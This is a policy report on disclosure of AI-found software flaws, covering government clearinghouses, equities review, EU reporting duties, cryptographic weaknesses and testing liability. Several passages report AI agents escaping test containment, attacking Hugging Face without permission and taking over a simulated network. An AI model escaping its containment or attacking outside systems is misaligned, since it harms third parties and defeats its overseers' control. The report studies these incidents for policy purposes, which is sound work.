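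### Objections from makers and maintainers

Project Zero consulted the companies that receive most of its reports before it changed the policy. Their main objection was that suddenly cutting the deadline would expose users while the companies were still learning to patch faster. Project Zero accepted this, so it is shortening the deadline in steps. It thinks keeping a flaw secret still has some short-term benefit, even though attackers are now more likely to find it.

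Makers also feared that they would have to fix Project Zero's bugs before worse ones reported by people who set no deadline. A gradual schedule only postpones this problem. Project Zero hopes that companies will improve their whole patching system and eventually fix every flaw quickly. Some makers also worried that companies would stop trying if they could not possibly meet the deadline. Project Zero considers its timetable hard but realistic, though it has published no figures on how many makers could now meet a 30-day deadline.

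Volunteers have a different problem, since they can't necessarily work full time to meet a deadline. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) argues that the PHP emergency shows why companies should give open-source projects money and people. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its cybersecurity tools.

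In response, Anthropic offers to include a suggested patch where possible, agree on a pace before it sends a large batch of reports, and give eligible maintainers free scans and six months of its Claude Ultra subscription. These offers should save time on routine fixes, but they do less to address the shortage of specialists and slow decisions that the PHP Foundation blamed for its own delay. If a project with two experts uses a model to draft ten patches, the experts still have to approve them.

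In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Emily Fox (2026) of the software company Red Hat objects to letting the speed of AI set the timetable, arguing that speed cannot replace a process that depends on people and trust. Attackers, however, do not have to take part in that process. Trust between finders and makers can prevent a leak, but it has no effect on someone who finds the flaw independently.

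Hurried patches can also fail. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists November outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the NSA, which suggested that the rush to patch was itself breaking systems. The timing alone doesn't prove that, and all of these outages came before the new deadlines could have had much effect. PHP's incomplete fix is clearer evidence that errors can remain even after two months of work with AI models testing the patch. A maker with 30 days would have less time to catch them.

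Silvanovich answers that makers need ways to protect users before a patch is ready, such as temporarily turning off the faulty feature. They need these anyway, because an attacker may find the flaw first and will give them no time. Turning off a feature works if few people use it, but protecting users before a patch is much harder when the flaw is in a processor or in an internet standard that thousands of products follow. Project Zero says it will continue to grant rare exceptions for cases like Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for changes to standards and for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

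## Governments and AI-found flaws, June to December 2026

A finder who sets a 30-day disclosure deadline can still tell a government about the flaw on the first day. In July 2026 the United States opened a federal clearinghouse to receive reports of flaws found with AI. In December Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about a discovery concerning encryption before they told the public. The order that created the clearinghouse does not settle whether agencies may use a company's report for spying as well as for fixing the flaw.

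### The order and the clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and the NSA when setting it up. Members would coordinate their searches so that they did not all scan the same programs. The clearinghouse would also find and confirm flaws itself, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

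The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it is based in the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers. The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

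Officials said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already taking in flaws, while its staff were still building a system to distribute them without leaks. It would have been safer to finish that system first, because until a clearinghouse can pass flaws on, it is just one more store of unpatched flaws for thieves to attack.

Several specialists objected to the choice of the Treasury. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the choice, but Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and software makers trust CERT/CC and CISA after decades of working with them and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor noted that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and he would rather restore the staff and partnerships it has lost under Trump. The clearinghouse's funding is also uncertain,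 since the Treasury made no specific request for it for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Companies take part voluntarily, and the order does not require anyone who finds a flaw to report it. The order also invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, but it disclaims any power to license AI models. In practice, a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may hesitate to refuse. The same month, according to The Record, the administration forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos offline, and relented only weeks later.

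The launch announcement also left out the terms participants would most want to know. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists the missing terms as who may join, how long findings stay among the members, and whether a software maker may warn customers outside the programme. Anthropic's partners had run into this last problem in Project Glasswing two months earlier.

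### How a report moves through VINCE

Gold Eagle relies on an existing website, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), where finders, software makers and CERT/CC can privately discuss unpatched flaws. VINCE is run by CERT/CC's parent, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

Accounts differ on whether reports go first to Gold Eagle or to VINCE. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) summarizes a CISA notice of 14 August under which Gold Eagle first sorts reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes the opposite order, in which anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, anonymously if they wish, and VINCE refers it to Gold Eagle. Reports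 can probably enter through either system. CISA's guidance, as Wiley quotes it, tells people to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure, which suggests that Gold Eagle is meant for large batches of AI findings and that a person with one flaw can go straight to VINCE.

Suppose an AI developer submits reports of 400 suspected flaws in open-source libraries. Gold Eagle's software checks which reports look real, merges duplicates and ranks the rest. The qualifying reports become cases, and CERT/CC contacts the maintainers and any companies that ship the same code. The developer can join those discussions if it has left its contact details. Under its ordinary policy, CERT/CC then publishes an advisory 45 days after the report.

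CERT/CC may not be able to keep up. Moussouris said it lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Anthropic alone sent maintainers an average of 21 reports a day between May and November. If an analyst first opened a case two months after the report, a 45-day limit counted from the report would have passed before the maintainer could start on a fix. CERT/CC would have to count from the day it contacted the maintainer instead, and the flaw would stay secret and unpatched for longer.

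Most finders will probably keep reporting to the software's maker first. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, expects people to use Gold Eagle when a flaw "needs national coordination". That would suit flaws like the ones in PHP, where somebody has to warn thousands of operators at once. Lorenc also doubts that confirming reports is still the main problem, because organizations have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. He and others see more value in telling hospitals and utilities which patches matter and what to do if they cannot install them.

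Moussouris also doubted that duplicate searches could be prevented, since researchers outside the programme will scan whatever they like. She thought federal agencies could at least stop duplicating each other's work.

### Whether the NSA can use the reports

The order neither allows nor forbids intelligence agencies to exploit a flaw that a company has reported, and it does not mention the VEP. It gives the clearinghouse only defensive tasks. The NSA is to advise the Treasury on forming the clearinghouse, but that role does not give it a right to read the reports. However, the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the NSA's power to break into foreign computers.

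In the passages that Wiley, Jamison and Cybersecurity Dive quote, CISA's guidance describes how the software receives, confirms and merges reports, but sets no limit on which officials may read them or for what purpose. The White House promised information for "defenders across the federal government and the private sector", according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. That wording does not exclude the NSA, which has a defensive branch. A day after the launch, the NSA joined CISA and three foreign organizations in publishing advice to software makers on handling reports from outside researchers.

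The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which officials say Gold Eagle depends on, may set a firmer limit. Agencies can use information that companies share under the Act only for listed purposes, mainly protecting computer systems, identifying threats and flaws, and dealing with certain serious crimes. Breaking into a foreign official's phone to collect intelligence is not on the list. But the Act also requires the Department of Homeland Security to pass on what it receives through its automated system to other agencies, including the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA might therefore receive a report of a flaw but have no right to use that report for spying.

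This protection covers only reports that count as shared under the Act, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. It is also hard to enforce once someone has read a report. An analyst who learns that an image library mishandles memory can look for a similar flaw in nearby code, and nobody could easily prove where the idea came from.

How the government learned of a flaw determines whether the VEP applies. The U.S. Government's 2017 charter covers any new and secret flaw of which the government "obtains knowledge", and a report to Gold Eagle fits that wording. Elsewhere the charter gives its aim as disclosing flaws "discovered by the USG", which would exclude flaws found by a company. The broader wording is the safer guide because it defines when a review is needed. Gold Eagle also searches for flaws with models such as Mythos, and the charter clearly covers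 any that federal staff find that way.

Most reports should still escape review, because the charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the software's maker is aware of it. The difficult case is a report that waits months in an analyst's queue before anyone tells the maker, since the research exemption covers only rapid disclosure. A company that doesn't want its finding to reach the review board can avoid this by telling the maker first, or on the same day.

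The NSA can also find flaws without help from Gold Eagle. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* describes early trials in which the agency was reportedly impressed by how quickly the model found vulnerabilities. Officials did not reveal which flaws it found, and it is unclear whether any part of the government has used Mythos for offensive operations. On 5 June Trump issued a further memorandum, NSPM-11, on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. A ban on using companies' reports would not cover flaws that the agencies find with those models.

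### Whether the equities review must change

In September, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who had both written or spoken about the VEP for years, called for it to change. They argued in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI will uncover so many flaws that the United States needs a new approach to how it keeps some of them for offensive operations. Rapid7, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, has also asked the government to update the process and invest more in the public catalogues of flaws.

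They have a good case on workload, because the review board considers flaws one at a time and normally meets once a month. If agencies submitted flaws as fast as Anthropic reports them, about 630 would arrive each month. If the agencies disagreed on one in five, the board would have 126 cases to consider, which would take 21 hours at ten minutes each.

Rediscovery is a stronger reason for change than workload. The board looks again at a flaw it has kept secret after a year. At RAND's rate, someone else finds about 5.7 per cent of flaws in that time. If the true rate were now 50 per cent a year, the board would have an even chance of reviewing a secret that someone else already shared. To bring the risk between reviews back to 5.7 per cent, the interval T in years would have to satisfy

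1 − exp(−0.693T) = 0.057

which gives T ≈ 0.085, or about 31 days. The 50 per cent figure is hypothetical, but the calculation shows how an annual review that was reasonable in 2017 could become far too slow. It would also multiply the board's work by twelve for every flaw it kept.

AI also changes the value of keeping a flaw secret. An agency that can find a replacement in a few days loses little by disclosing the flaw it has. That favours disclosure, unless flaws are so common that disclosing one makes no difference. In 2014 the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse, so that each repair takes something away from attackers, or dense, so that attackers simply pick another. The 146 zero-days that Kim and colleagues found in twelve Windows components seem to be evidence that flaws are dense. But Mozilla's hundreds of repairs in a month suggest that even a dense supply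 may run down when the software's maker searches with the same tools. Agencies could test this on a given product by searching it repeatedly and recording whether the number of new flaws falls.

Defenders of the present process can argue that disclosing a flaw protects nobody if the maker cannot fix it. Maintainers are already far behind with Anthropic's reports, thousands more from the government would add to the backlog, and each extra copy of a report could leak. These are good reasons to send reports at a pace maintainers can manage, but they do not justify using the flaws for spying in the meantime. The charter has no separate category for a flaw the government holds only because the maker is busy.

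Officials may also object that rivals will not follow, so an American agency that discloses more flaws would lose access to foreign targets while its Chinese counterparts keep theirs. But a patch for a widely used product also stops Chinese hackers from using the flaw. Which effect is larger depends on whether those hackers already have the flaw. The more AI helps different groups find the same flaws independently, the more likely it is that they do.

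A rule with fixed defaults would suit the new numbers of flaws better than a committee that judges every case. For example, the government could automatically disclose all flaws in widely used open-source software, and let permission to keep any other flaw secret expire after a month unless an agency made a new case for keeping it. Such a rule would be cruder than the present review, and the agencies would sometimes lose a valuable source of intelligence. It would also need some check on the total number of flaws kept secret, which British inspectors raised with GCHQ in 2019.

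### Finds by government testers

Government testers now run exercises in which AI models can find new flaws. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about its hardest simulated company network. The two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without help. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and put no defenders in the network. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than the institute intended. But the institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research to get through.

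A model that has to do its own research may exploit an unknown flaw in a product that real companies use, which makes the institute the finder of a zero-day. The institute reported how often the models succeeded, the test conditions and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, none of which would help a thief repeat the attack. The transcripts would help, so they need the same protection as an exploit until someone has checked them for new flaws.

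The institute can probably keep a flaw it finds out of Britain's Equities Process by reporting it directly to the software's maker. But a small team with a difficult kernel flaw has good reason to ask the NCSC for help confirming it, and that request alone could bring the flaw into that intelligence review.

The American testing centre, CAISI, is subject to the VEP unless it plans to disclose a flaw rapidly. Order 14409 gives the NSA a larger role. The agencies must develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". If the NSA finds a zero-day while assessing a model, an agency that might want to use the flaw already has it. The order has no separate rule for this, so the VEP remains the only published check.

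The developer's agreement with the government could matter more than either. Under the order, the government's early access to a model is subject to terms on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. A developer could use those terms to bar the government from keeping secret any flaw it finds with the model. But a loosely written nondisclosure clause, meant to protect the developer's secrets, might let an agency invoke the VEP's partner exception and keep a browser flaw secret without a full review.

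The 30-day window also weakens the case for keeping such flaws secret. Suppose the NSA receives a model on 1 March and finds a browser zero-day on 4 March. If another agency objects to keeping the flaw secret, the review can last until early May. But the developer gives the model to its trusted partners on 31 March, so dozens of organizations might be able to use it to test the same browser before the board votes. An agency should assume that someone else will find such a flaw soon after the model is released.

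### The European duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union has made reporting compulsory, but for a narrower group of flaws. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products. The rule covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, including products already on sale before then, wherever the manufacturer is based. The Act's main security requirements take effect in December 2027.

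A manufacturer that learns of such a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national response team. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other member states but can hold them back for security reasons. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

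Testing a model does not by itself create a duty to report under Article 14. Google has to report exploited flaws in Chrome because it makes Chrome, but a Google team that tests a model on someone else's software has no such duty. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects have a lighter duty, to the extent that they take part in development, and the Act exempts them from fines. A volunteer who publishes code without selling it has no duty to report.

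A flaw that a model exploits only inside an authorized test does not meet the Act's definition, which requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw in a system "without permission of the system owner". An evaluator that attacks its own machines has the owner's permission and no malicious purpose. The Act's preamble confirms this reading by excluding flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. The manufacturer may still report such a flaw voluntarily.

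| What has happened | Must the software's maker report it? |
|---|---|
| A model exploits a zero-day on the evaluator's own test machines | No |
| A criminal independently uses the same flaw, and the maker has reliable evidence | Yes, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| A thief steals the exploit from the evaluator but has not used it | Not yet, because the duty depends on use |
| A model leaves the test and uses the flaw against an outside company | Unclear, because the Act does not define "malicious actor" |

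OpenAI's agents did what the last row describes when they broke into Hugging Face in July, two months before the duty began. Hugging Face had not given permission, but no person appears to have intended the attack. A lawyer could argue that a malicious actor must be someone with a hostile purpose, which a misbehaving program may lack. A cautious maker would report anyway, because the victim's systems are just as exposed whether or not the attack was intended, and a needless report would do the maker much less harm than a fine.

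Chinese makers must report every flaw within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The European duty applies only after an attacker has exploited a flaw, so it gives governments less to misuse. Other attackers may still not know about the flaw, however, and in 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that agencies might use the reports for surveillance. An evaluator who finds a flaw nobody else knows about has less to worry about, because telling a European maker does not by itself require the maker to tell its government.

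### Weaknesses in encryption

Disclosure customs rely on somebody being able to write a patch, which is not possible for a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Neither finding affected a system in use, so the lack of a patch did not matter and Anthropic could publish both without exposing anyone.

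On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and said they were not in the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

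Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's NCSC, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported. The NCSC saw no immediate threat either. Its confirmation is better evidence than the companies' word alone, although the public cannot repeat the check.

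Outsiders can check some kinds of weakness more easily than others. Cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) distinguishes a full attack from a small improvement in speed. The attack on HAWK broke a weaker version of the scheme within hours, so anyone with the code could watch it recover keys and sign messages. Even with an improvement like the one on AES, the attack is too slow to run in full, so experts must check the argument instead. A computer-checked proof helps only if it proves the right theorem.

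If the December weaknesses allow a practical attack, the companies could prove it without publishing the method. An outsider could create a new key and ask them to forge a signature for it. A valid signature would be convincing because guessing one is infeasible. However, the test would reveal which algorithm was weak, which the companies have so far kept secret. If the weaknesses only make an attack somewhat easier, no such test is possible and outsiders must rely on experts who have seen the work.

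### Why a deadline fits badly

A disclosure deadline works by pressuring the one party that can release a fix. But a weak algorithm may be in a standard from one organization, software from hundreds of companies and devices from thousands more, and none of them can solve the problem alone. A browser and a website, for instance, can use a new algorithm only if both support it. The makers of certificates, payment terminals and cars have to change too, and some old devices cannot be updated.

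The switch therefore takes years. Willison (2026) quotes Green calling the move from current public-key methods to post-quantum ones a "historic transition" that was already under way. In 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft timetable that allowed until 2035 to complete it. A 30-day deadline counted from the joint statement would end on 4 January 2027, and a 90-day deadline on 5 March. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what is wrong, have given themselves until as late as June. Publishing the method at either deadline could therefore expose companies that had worked as fast as the finders.

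Switching algorithms can't repair some of the damage. An eavesdropper who recorded encrypted messages years ago may be able to read them once the method is known, because they remain encrypted with the old algorithm. Patching an ordinary software flaw at least prevents future attacks through it, but switching algorithms today protects only new messages and does nothing for copies that someone else already holds.

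Keeping a weakness secret throughout the transition risks someone else finding it in the meantime. At RAND's rediscovery rate for software flaws, the chance of that over three years would be about 16 per cent. At the hypothetical rate of 50 per cent a year, it would be nearly 88 per cent. Neither rate is based on cryptographic weaknesses, and a mathematical weakness may be much harder to find than a memory error. But other developers will soon have models as strong as the ones that made these discoveries, and they now know there are weaknesses to find.

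The companies announced the remedy before the weakness. Network operators learn that they should move to the new standards faster, without attackers learning where to look. This works only because a replacement already exists. However, an operator with ten systems to convert cannot tell which is most urgent. Each reassurance also narrows the attackers' search. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which leaves attackers one fewer candidate to examine.

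A schedule tied to progress in replacing the algorithm would suit such a case better than a single date. The finders could name the algorithm once the largest browsers and hosting companies had switched, and publish the method when use of the old algorithm fell below an agreed share of traffic. They would still need a final date, since otherwise the slowest industry could delay publication forever. Anthropic's new policy already allows a separate timetable for changes to standards, and CERT/CC made a similar exception in 2000, but neither specifies a number of days.

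Telling the US government first was reasonable because the weakness was not confined to one company's product. NIST writes many of the standards that other countries use, and federal agencies can require changes to their own networks and brief allies, as they did with Britain. But the NSA also collects foreign communications, and a weakness in widely used encryption would be valuable to it until the transition ends. The NSA might be able to apply the method to messages it has already stored, and foreign governments and companies that were not briefed early have to trust that it will not.

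The VEP does little to reassure them. Under the charter, the government either tells "the vendor/supplier" about a flaw or keeps it secret for a time, but an algorithm that thousands of companies use has no single vendor. The public now knows from the joint statement that a weakness exists, so the government can no longer keep that secret. Officials can still influence when the companies release the method, and until then the agencies already briefed can use what they learned.

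## Whether these duties deter testing

An evaluator that finds a zero-day has to confirm it, guard it, report it and often wait months for a fix. If that burden is heavy enough, evaluators may avoid testing models on real browsers and kernels, and the public would learn less about what AI models can do to them. The claim that these duties deter testing could mean that they take money and staff time, that they change which targets evaluators choose, or that they stop tests altogether, and each version needs different evidence.

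### What would count as evidence

| Claim | What would support it | What does not prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The duties cost money and staff | Hours and fees spent on each flaw, from the find to publication | A long backlog, which may only mean that the model finds a lot |
| They change the choice of target | Records of targets that evaluators rejected, with the reasons | The popularity of tests on old flaws, which are also easier to grade |
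| They stop tests | Test plans that evaluators dropped because of the duties and did not replace | A pause after an accident, or a lack of published tests |

A simple inequality connects the claims. Suppose that a test is worth B to the evaluator and costs C to run. The evaluator expects to find n zero-days, each of which costs d to handle. There is also a probability p of a leak or an escape, which would cost the evaluator L. The test is worth running if

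B > C + nd + pL

The extra burden stops the test only if B is larger than C but smaller than the whole right-hand side. If B is below C, the evaluator would have skipped the test anyway. If B exceeds the whole right-hand side, the test still goes ahead but is more burdensome. An evaluator can also avoid most of the burden by testing on old flaws, where n is close to zero. The duties could therefore shift many tests to safer targets without reducing their number.

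Handling the flaws can cost more than finding them. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per task, or roughly $31,000 for all 898 tasks in ExploitGym. If handling each zero-day took a researcher eight hours at $100 an hour, the 146 that Kim and colleagues' models found in Windows would take 1,168 hours and cost about $117,000. The eight hours are an assumption, but even at two hours per flaw, the work would cost about as much as the whole ExploitGym run.

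Anthropic's programme supports the claim that these duties are burdensome, but counts against the claim that they stop testing. The company kept searching for flaws even though it lacked the capacity to report all those it had already confirmed.

### Reasons that evaluators have given

Anthropic's disclosure policy sets the clearest written limit on targets. It covers closed-source software (programs whose makers keep the source code private) only where Anthropic has "appropriate authorization" to do security research. The policy does not expressly forbid other tests, but if Anthropic found a flaw in a closed-source product that it had tested without permission, the policy would give it no procedure to follow. That is a good reason to prefer open-source targets, or products whose makers have agreed to testing. Some researchers do test closed-source products, as Kim and colleagues did when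 they searched twelve components of Windows.

Some academic evaluators say they limited their tests because of possible misuse. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied what models can still achieve after they would normally give up. The researchers used only patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and did not release the exploits. They explain in their ethics statement that methods for drawing out such abilities could help attackers as well as defenders. This concern does not depend on any duty to report flaws.

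*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* released its test code but not the Windows images and binaries, which are under licence. The licensing made the test harder for others to repeat, regardless of the rules on disclosure.

Other choices concerned measurement. Wang and colleagues took V8 flaws only from reports filed after 2024, when the engine's inner sandbox was on by default, so that they could test models against it fairly. They list ExploitGym's omission of Windows, iOS and Android as a limitation but do not explain it. They may have wanted to avoid disclosure work or found Linux easier to run in large numbers.

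Cancelled tests rarely lead to papers, so the published literature offers little evidence about them. An institute could provide much better evidence by recording each target it rejects and the main reason. The record would not need to name the product, so it would not help an attacker. Without such records, neither the lack of complaints about disclosure nor the lack of kernel tests shows whether the duties deter testing.

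OpenAI did pause tests after the escapes of July and September 2026, but it did so because it could not contain its models. If containment counts as part of custody, custody delayed some tests.

### Permission and hacking law

An evaluator's legal risk depends largely on whose computer the model attacks. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. An evaluator that attacks a browser installed on its own machine is authorized to use that machine. The software's licence may still forbid reverse engineering, which could lead to a contract dispute. To attack a live website or cloud service, the evaluator needs the operator's permission.

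The Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 against using the CFAA to prosecute good-faith security research. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, helped develop its approach, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The policy reassures people who test carefully, but it applies only to federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still apply their own laws.

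The law is less clear if a model escapes and attacks a stranger's computer. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Bailey told Johnson that, as the law stands, he would not look to the CFAA for such a case. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some other experts expect criminal cases to face an extremely high burden, although lawsuits are possible.

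Each incident makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argued to Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they might. A federal appeals court has also considered who is responsible for an agent's actions and, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), took the view that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law, but the person using it might.

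Criminal law therefore gives evaluators a reason to fix known weaknesses in their test equipment, but little reason to avoid using real software on an isolated machine. Civil liability is harder to predict. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). A large developer can set money aside for possible claims, but a small laboratory may have to ask its university's lawyers for permission, and they may well refuse.

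### Protection for companies that share reports

According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits the liability of companies that share information about cyber threats and defences, shields competitors that cooperate on security from antitrust claims, and protects the shared information from use in regulatory enforcement. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the bill moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026.

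Congress has struggled to agree on a longer renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

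If the Act lapsed, it would probably reduce sharing more than testing. An evaluator can test a browser and report a flaw to its maker without relying on the Act, as researchers did long before 2015. The Act's protections matter more when several AI developers compare findings or submit them to Gold Eagle. Even while the Act is in force, companies may be unsure whether it covers everything they do through Gold Eagle. The law firm Wiley suggests that the clearinghouse's own contract terms could fill the gap, and those terms would remain in force if the Act lapsed.

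### State bills and access to models

Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten AI bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four were already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large AI developers, which must typically publish a safety plan, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. The bills don't make security research a crime, but they also lack a safe harbour, a rule that protects good-faith researchers who use an AI model to test a system with permission.

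Any effect on research would be indirect. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to make its model refuse requests that look like hacking, and under most of the bills it has no reason to check whether the user has permission. Disclose.io calls this an inference and notes that AI companies refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The bills also concern disasters, with thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An ordinary test would cause far less harm than that, but developers may restrict any ability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster.

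State measures differ in whether they cover authorized testing. A Michigan bill covers attacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model and does not distinguish a criminal from a hired tester. Its definition of deploying a model excludes evaluating one, which protects a developer that tests its own model but not a researcher who uses the model on someone else's system. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, which excludes permitted tests, but it does not stop a developer from treating those tests as misuse.

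Wang and colleagues found that with OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. In 88.2 per cent of cases, the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. For their main results, the researchers needed the special access that OpenAI and Anthropic give to approved security researchers. An academic without that access could not have measured what GPT-5.5 can do. This is direct evidence that a filter against misuse can stop a test, but not that a duty to disclose flaws can. The filters also let a developer choose who may test its model's full capabilities.

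### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and misled the public about its safeguards.

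In the complaint, Bonta criticizes OpenAI for deliberately omitting or removing safeguards while it experiments with its models. Evaluators commonly do the same, but he mainly objects to running such models where they could escape and weren't monitored closely enough. In the opening argument, he doesn't object to finding zero-days on an isolated machine. An evaluator with better containment and monitoring would be in a much stronger position.

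According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the violations. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. Court orders restricting how OpenAI tests could matter more to the company than a $400,000 penalty.

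OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

The suit could discourage companies from keeping good records, since a company that looks carefully for escapes gives a prosecutor more incidents to count. But Bonta also complains that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, so hiding them is risky too. It is too early to tell whether the suit has changed anyone's testing. If it does, evaluators will most likely spend more on containment.

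### Whether smaller evaluators can afford the same tests

Large developers kept testing models on real software throughout 2026, as Anthropic's open-source searches and the PHP audits showed. These developers run much of this software themselves, so each fix protects them too. Testing also brings them publicity, and Project Glasswing gave large companies that could become bigger customers access to Anthropic's model.

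In the inequality, B is large for these companies, so nd seldom determines whether they test. Their behaviour is good evidence that the duties do not stop well-funded developers from testing, but it provides little evidence about anyone else.

A team at the University of Illinois has also handled zero-days successfully. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 344 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and Firefox's JavaScript engine. Their grading system runs every proof of concept on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the software, which makes it easier to notice when a model has found something that still works. The project turned up two V8 zero-days and a Firefox bug that someone else had already reported. Google immediately fixed one of the V8 flaws, a sandbox escape, and paid a $20,000 bounty.

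At $100 an hour, that bounty would pay for 200 hours of work. The team also gained recognition when OpenAI adopted the benchmark to test its newest models. Two zero-days are manageable, but the 146 in Windows would take one person about 29 weeks at eight hours each. That is longer than many student projects last, and most flaws don't earn $20,000.

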